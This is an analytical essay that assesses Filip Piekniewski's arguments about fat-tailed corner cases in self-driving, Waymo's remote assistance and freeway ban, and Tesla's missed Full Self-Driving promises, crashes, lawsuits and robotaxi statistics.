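The Gaussian is the bell curve. Its extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the average, and the error in an average of *n* samples shrinks as 1/√*n*. The Pareto and Cauchy distributions are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to affect the average substantially. With α = 1.5, the Pareto distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance, and the error shrinks only as 1/*n*^(1/3).

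The Cauchy curve looks much like a bell but has no mean. The largest of *n* samples is typically about as large as *n*, so it still affects the average noticeably after dividing by *n*. An average of a million samples is exactly as erratic as a single sample.

Piekniewski showed that this can ruin learning. He took two overlapping groups of numbers, centered on −1 and 1, and had a simple program look for the best dividing point between them. The program moved its guess towards each new sample in ever smaller steps. With Gaussian data it arrived at zero, the correct answer, but with Cauchy data it stopped at a different value on every run.

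Another of his experiments shows that statistics that work for independent events can fail badly when something affects all of them together. The average of 80,000 independent random pixels, each between 0 and 1, usually strays from one half by only about 0.001. He then added the same small random amount, at most 0.012, to every pixel. Nobody would notice the change in the picture, but it could shift the average by up to twelve times its normal scatter.

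### From averages to corner cases

Piekniewski then considered the set of all images that would be a corner case for a self-driving car. He thought it "not inconceivable" that this set is also fat-tailed, and in a space with thousands of dimensions. If so, a company can learn almost nothing about the next corner case from the ones it has collected, however many it has, and training on them is "doomed to fail". He made this argument against Tesla's plan to learn from its customers' cars.

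Piekniewski thinks people manage strange situations because they understand what produces them. Every corner case may be new, but it arises from familiar physics and human motives. He compares this with a simple random number generator, whose output looks patternless until someone plots each number against the one before it. This brings him back to networks that learn by predicting what happens next.

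He presented the fat tail of corner cases as an assumption, and the mathematics of averages does not establish it. An average of Cauchy samples doesn't settle because a single value can be enormous. But a mile of driving almost always adds zero to the crash count and rarely adds one, however bizarre the cause, so the average number of crashes per mile does settle. If crashes are roughly independent, 100 of them are enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, and 10,000 to within about 1%. Waymo's crash rate is therefore a meaningful measure even if no two of its crashes are alike.

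Other quantities are harder to estimate. A crash can injure one person or a busload, so severity may well be fat-tailed. Failures can also cluster. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) mentions storms, clock changes and Halloween costumes, any of which could cause many cars to fail on the same day. A rate measured in Phoenix may not hold in a city with snow.

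Whether more data helps a car learn is a separate matter, and a simple illustration shows that it can help even when the supply of new situations never ends. Rank all driving situations by how common they are, and suppose that the *k*-th has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². The tenth is then a hundredth as common as the first. After *n* encounters, a car will have met most kinds up to a rank of roughly √*n* and few of those beyond. The share of driving made up of unseen kinds is approximately

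Σ 1/*k*² over all *k* greater than √*n* ≈ 1/√*n*.

A more exact calculation puts the share of driving spent in unseen situations at 0.7/√*n* after *n* encounters. That is about 0.7% after 10,000 encounters and about 0.07% after a million. Infinitely many kinds of situation always remain unseen, so the next surprise will be new, as Piekniewski says, but such surprises make up a shrinking share of driving.

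This is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how fast the frequencies fall. If they fall as 1/*k*^1.1 instead, a hundred times more data removes only about a third of the unseen share. Nobody knows which rate is closer to that on real roads. Piekniewski's conclusion could be nearly right in practice, but it does not follow from the tail being endless.

### Two other accounts of the tail

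Koopman raised a similar worry with simpler arithmetic. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally rare kinds of surprise, each will turn up about ten times and the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the test will reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those will raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

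Koopman draws a different conclusion from Piekniewski. He thinks a developer has to catch enough cases, not all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk, and the car has to stay safe when it meets something new. In 2026 he did not think robotaxis had reached that point, and he expected it to take easily another decade, if it happened at all.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is more hopeful about the direction of progress, if not its speed. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and so on, takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. Waymo had given him a perfect demonstration ride around 2014, and he had wrongly concluded that the product was close.

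Karpathy still considered self-driving cars "nowhere near done", because the fleets were small, the service was uneconomical and more people were helping remotely than passengers might think, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. His account is still much more favorable to the industry than Piekniewski's. If each extra nine takes a hundred times more data, as in the illustration above, the work per nine can stay constant only if engineers learn far more from each case than that it exists. Waymo's expansion since then suggests that it has kept adding nines.

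### How Waymo copes

Waymo limits how often its cars face situations they are not prepared for, so the cars do not need to understand the world as people do. The company maps the streets in detail, combines lidar with other sensors, and keeps the cars inside a geofenced area. When the software is uncertain how to proceed, the car can slow down or stop and request help from a remote worker, who might choose a lane or sketch a path for it. An unfamiliar situation then only delays the passenger, provided the car detects that it needs help.

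Koopman sees remote assistance as the industry's unspoken admission that it cannot train its cars for everything. He does not object to it if companies do it safely. For that, the car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote worker must then understand the scene, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and avoid making a mistake that the car cannot correct.

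A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed one weakness of this arrangement. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stood in the streets while requests for confirmation piled up. One car with an available helper can easily handle a dark traffic light. The problem became serious because hundreds of requests had the same cause, much as in Piekniewski's experiment with the pixels. Koopman has since urged companies to plan their staffing for such surges and for earthquakes and hurricanes.

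On freeways, Waymo's cars kept going when they should have stopped. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway driving everywhere else, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

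These failures are the best recent evidence for Piekniewski's view of corner cases. Roadworks are common, but every site arranges its cones, signs and workers differently, and a driver who understands why the cones are there can handle an unfamiliar layout. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on May 18. Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars still entered closed lanes. The new restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work, though its cars continue to carry passengers on city streets.

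## Tesla's self-driving promises and his case against them

Waymo runs its own driverless cars inside mapped areas, whereas Tesla sold cars to the public and promised that later software updates would let them drive themselves anywhere. Tesla has charged for this promise since 2016 under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD). Piekniewski first argued that Tesla could not keep the promise. He later argued that the company knew it could not, which is a more serious accusation and much harder to prove.

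### Musk's deadlines

| Date | What Musk promised | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Driving is "a basically solved problem"; complete autonomy in under two years | Not met |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 | Not met |
| February 2018 | The same drive in three to six months | Musk dropped it as a priority that August |
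| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| July 2020 | The basics of Level 5 complete that year | Not met |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June | Opened in June with a safety monitor in each car; first rides without one in January 2026 |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026 | About 2,000 robotaxis on the Texas register; customers must still supervise their cars |
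| January 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year | Eight cities in Texas and Florida |

In 2021 Piekniewski called the belief that driving was nearly solved "a giant delusion and a bluff". He blamed others besides Musk, noting that the investor Marc Andreessen had declared in 2013 that Google basically had self-driving cars working.

In February 2018 Musk told investors that Tesla could have made the coast-to-coast drive, but only with code specialized for that one route. Piekniewski had heard a rumor that the car could not complete the trip without about 30 disengagements. Musk also said that progress in neural networks was "kind of exponential", so the car would seem a lame driver for a long time and then suddenly a very good one. Piekniewski saw no exponential improvement in image recognition or in the distances test cars drove between disengagements.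 He read Musk's statement as an admission that Tesla lacked the technology and hoped a sudden jump in progress would save it from disgrace and lawsuits.

That was a fair reading in 2018. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* that Musk was still praising the software's "exponential improvement" seven years later. By then, however, the software deserved some praise. In *Dammit! Tesla's Self-Driving Has Gotten Amazing*, the journalist pogueman writes that Tesla replaced some 300,000 lines of code in 2024 with a system that learns from videos of human driving, and calls the result "positively freakish".

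Piekniewski had ridiculed this idea. In 2018 Karpathy, then still at Tesla, was promoting "software 2.0", in which engineers train programs instead of writing them. Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that it would fail like the self-programming computers of the 1980s, whose failure helped bring on an AI winter. Tesla's software improved most after the company fully adopted software 2.0.

### Autonomy Day

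At Tesla's Autonomy Day, an investor event in April 2019, Musk said that all Teslas in production already had the technology to drive without human intervention and that he expected more than a million self-driving Teslas by mid-2020, according to Fortune (2019). Investors were unimpressed, and Tesla's shares fell 3.9%.

In *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, Piekniewski (2019) put the chances of a million robotaxis in 2020 at zero. That November he correctly predicted "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none until at least the end of 2023.

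Piekniewski was answering an OpenAI researcher who thought Tesla's approach had to work because its fleet could collect so much data. Besides the long tail, he gave several reasons it might not. Drivers avoid awkward situations, so the data would contain too few of them. In training, ordinary driving could outweigh the rare cases that matter. Self-driving cars would also change how other people behave on the road, creating situations that no human driver had recorded. And the computer in the car might be too small.

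His doubt about the computer has proved justified. In 2019 Tesla began fitting its cars with a computer called HW3, which is now in roughly four million of them. According to *Self-driving & robotaxis*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that a hardware bug leaves HW3 with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. The newsletter AGI Friday praises recent FSD, but only version 14 or later running on the successor, which is found in cars built from about mid-2023. Many customers therefore bought a car that Musk had described as ready for autonomy but that cannot run the best version of the software.

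### Evidence that Tesla knew better

For 2019, the year of Autonomy Day, Tesla reported 12.2 autonomous test miles to California. Since the company had given investors demonstration rides, Piekniewski concluded that most of its demonstrations had not counted as autonomous and were "simply a hoax to dupe investors", unless Tesla "forgot" to report them. But leaving the rides out may have been lawful. California's reporting rules covered autonomous test vehicles, not driver assistance, and a ride with an employee supervising at the wheel could count as Level 2 driver assistance. Tesla would then not have hidden test miles, but it would have given investors rides in a driver-assistance system at an event about autonomy.

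Tesla's emails with the California DMV are stronger evidence. PlainSite, a website that publishes legal records, obtained them through a public-records request. In them, Tesla classified the system it was selling and testing as Level 2. flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a hostile timeline of Musk's claims, adds that Tesla's lawyers assured the DMV in writing that the product would remain driver assistance, while Musk was telling investors that the driver would soon be optional. Tesla could reply that the letters described a particular release and Musk described the goal. Both can be true, but customers and investors mostly heard about the goal.

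The DMV's notes of a March 2021 call are more awkward for Musk. They record CJ Moore, an Autopilot engineer, as saying that Musk's public claim about reaching Level 5 that year did not match engineering reality. The notes are a DMV official's summary, and Moore was comparing a forecast with the software as it stood, which nobody expects to match exactly. Even so, the notes show that an engineer close to the work did not believe the forecast and that Tesla's staff were willing to tell a regulator so.

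Piekniewski found the 2016 video impressive when it came out, but by 2021 he was describing it as the product of many failed attempts, and he thought the Autonomy Day rides were no different. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Autopilot engineer, later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that the film was meant to portray what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy. Companies often film prototypes this way, but this video opened with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. That was untrue, because drivers had to intervene during the test runs.

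### Hoax, fraud and the courts

Tesla raised capital ten days after Musk's robotaxi pitch. Piekniewski thinks that if the emails are genuine, this was "Theranos level fraudulent". A jury later convicted the founder of Theranos, a blood-testing company, of defrauding investors.

The evidence shows that Tesla knew its system was Level 2, but that does not establish fraud. Musk had promised investors a future product, and a missed forecast is fraud only if the speaker did not believe it. Piekniewski himself was unsure what Musk believed. In October 2018 he could not tell whether Musk had fallen for the hype or deliberately inflated it, and in 2021 he used the words "delusion" and "bluff" in the same sentence.

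Investors sued in February 2023, accusing Musk of securities fraud over his statements about when Teslas would drive themselves. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for investors to rely on. The investors were free to try again, and the dismissal did not establish that Musk believed the dates he gave.

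In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had violated the state's false-advertising laws, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot and now sells its remaining package as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The ruling matches much of Piekniewski's criticism of the marketing, but no court has upheld his accusation of investor fraud.

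### The Autopilot crashes

Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, drove into the trailer of a truck crossing a Florida highway. The car's sensors did not detect the truck, as Fortune (2016) reported. In a statement quoted by WRAL TechWire, Tesla called the death a tragic loss and said that Autopilot "still requires the driver to remain alert".

Piekniewski mentions the crash mainly for its aftermath. Mobileye, which supplied Autopilot's vision system, ended its relationship with Tesla, and he understood that it considered Tesla's use of the technology irresponsible. In 2017, the NTSB faulted both drivers as well as Autopilot's design. It found that the truck driver had failed to yield, and that Brown had relied too much on the automation and did not react. It also found that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the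 system on a road it was not meant for.

In May 2019 Piekniewski pointed to another fatal crash in Florida, very similar to Brown's, and counted it as at least the fourth documented Autopilot death. He contrasted this record with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which had no deaths and, he said, monitored its drivers while Tesla did not. Autopilot did monitor drivers by sensing whether their hands were moving the wheel, though the NTSB considered this a poor measure of attention. His comparison of deaths is weaker still, because he gave no mileage for either system and Super Cruise worked only on divided highways, where trucks do not cross the road.

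His main point still holds after these corrections. When a system steers well for hours, the driver has nothing to do and their attention drifts, yet they have a second or two to notice a failure and correct it. Calling such a system "Autopilot" or "Full Self-Driving" encourages people to trust it even more. Brad Ideas' *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* made the same complaint after Brown's death, noting that many owners treated Autopilot as a real self-driving system and that Tesla knew this.

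One objection to Piekniewski's case comes from a study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, which found that drivers using Autopilot stayed attentive. Piekniewski dismissed the study because it had not been peer reviewed and contradicted a large body of earlier research. The Drive's *Can Tesla Solve its Autopilot Problem?* raised another objection, arguing that Brown, a technology executive and Tesla enthusiast, must have known better than anyone that Autopilot was only Level 2. He probably did, but if someone that well informed still failed to react to a truck across his path, a warning in the manual is unlikely to protect everyone else.

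In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third to blame for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for his phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

Despite these criticisms, Piekniewski called Autopilot a "pretty impressive piece of engineering" in October 2018, though he said it was safe to use only as "fancy cruise control". He would have had much less to criticize if Tesla had sold it that way.

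### What FSD does now

FSD can now back out of a garage, drive to an address and park. Tesla began releasing version 15 in North America on November 21, 2026, and says it handles critical safety situations 25 times better than its predecessor, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. About 1.7 million people pay for FSD, which is still a Level 2 system that drivers have to supervise.

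A customer eventually made the coast-to-coast trip without intervening. According to AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, he is a lidar salesman, and his streak lasted 13,000 miles before he had to take over on snowy roads. That is far better than the 30 disengagements of the 2018 rumor, but supervision is still necessary, since the average American vehicle goes about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes. Angry Bear's *Tesla robotaxis aren't coming any time soon* (2026) relates that seven of the nine former Tesla data labelers Reuters interviewed said they would not ride in a car using FSD.

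### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 the company announced its first rides without this monitor, though AGI Friday doubted the claim at the time. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). The service now covers parts of Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a driver in every car.

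On September 3, 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. It now runs in Austin and Dallas, and Miami is due to follow on December 10. Musk also plans to sell a few to private buyers this month. Tesla staff still have to move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and the software that would let owners do this is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

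These are Level 4 taxis in geofenced areas, much like Waymo's but without lidar. They are a real achievement, but they differ from the car Musk described in 2016, which would drive its owner anywhere.

### Crash figures and open investigations

Tesla reports that between January 22 and October 18, 2026 its robotaxis caused no injuries, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October. Over that distance, the human crash rate Waymo uses for its own cities would produce about 12 injury crashes, and Waymo's own rate about two. Zero would be a good result if Tesla counted as Waymo does, but Tesla's claim covers only injuries its cars caused, whereas Waymo counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault.

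The company also claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not tell whether that figure included supervised driving.

Critics get much worse numbers by counting every crash. The website Electrek divided roughly 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes and got one every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate Tesla quotes, as Fortune (2026) reported. Most of those miles had a monitor on board. The crashes included two in which the car backed into something at 1 or 2 mph, which few human drivers would report. More recently, the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That count is weak evidence about safety without the severity of the crashes and the miles driven.

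Tesla claims that customers' cars using FSD have one-ninth as many major collisions as the American average. It counts crashes in which FSD switched off shortly before the impact, which is fair, and measures severity by airbag deployments. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* notes that the company does not publish injury rates. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that airbag crashes away from highways nearly tripled in a year, to 414 between January and September, and argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. These figures all measure the software and a supervising human together, so they cannot show how safe the car would be alone. Piekniewski made the same objection to early crash statistics from test fleets.

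The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has opened several inquiries:

- In October 2024 it began investigating about 2.4 million cars with FSD after four crashes in poor visibility.
- In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars over 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. They included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2025).
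- On September 3, 2026 it began an audit of how Tesla certified a car without manual controls as meeting federal safety standards, as set out in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).
- On October 9, 2026 it took up a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) includes three videos and no crashes.

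Deaths in customers' cars have continued too. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the crashes in federal records, but the records are so heavily redacted that the public cannot judge the software's role.

### "Pipe dream" and "here to stay"

In May 2021 Piekniewski wrote that it was "established beyond any uncertainty" that FSD was a pipe dream, and that Uber and Lyft drivers were therefore "here to stay for the foreseeable future".

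Piekniewski was too certain about FSD. Software descended from it now drives paying passengers with no supervisor in the car, and Tesla announced the first such rides in January 2026, less than five years after he ruled it out. But for people who bought the package in 2016, he has been right for a decade. Their cars never became autonomous, and owners of the newest models still have to watch the road.

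His forecast about drivers has held up better. People still do most of the driving for Uber and Lyft, and Tesla employs drivers in California. But Tesla had about 420 robotaxis in Texas at the start of September 2026 and 1,958 on the state's register three months later. Not all of them are carrying passengers yet, but if the fleet keeps growing at that rate, his forecast may not hold for much longer in Austin or Dallas.
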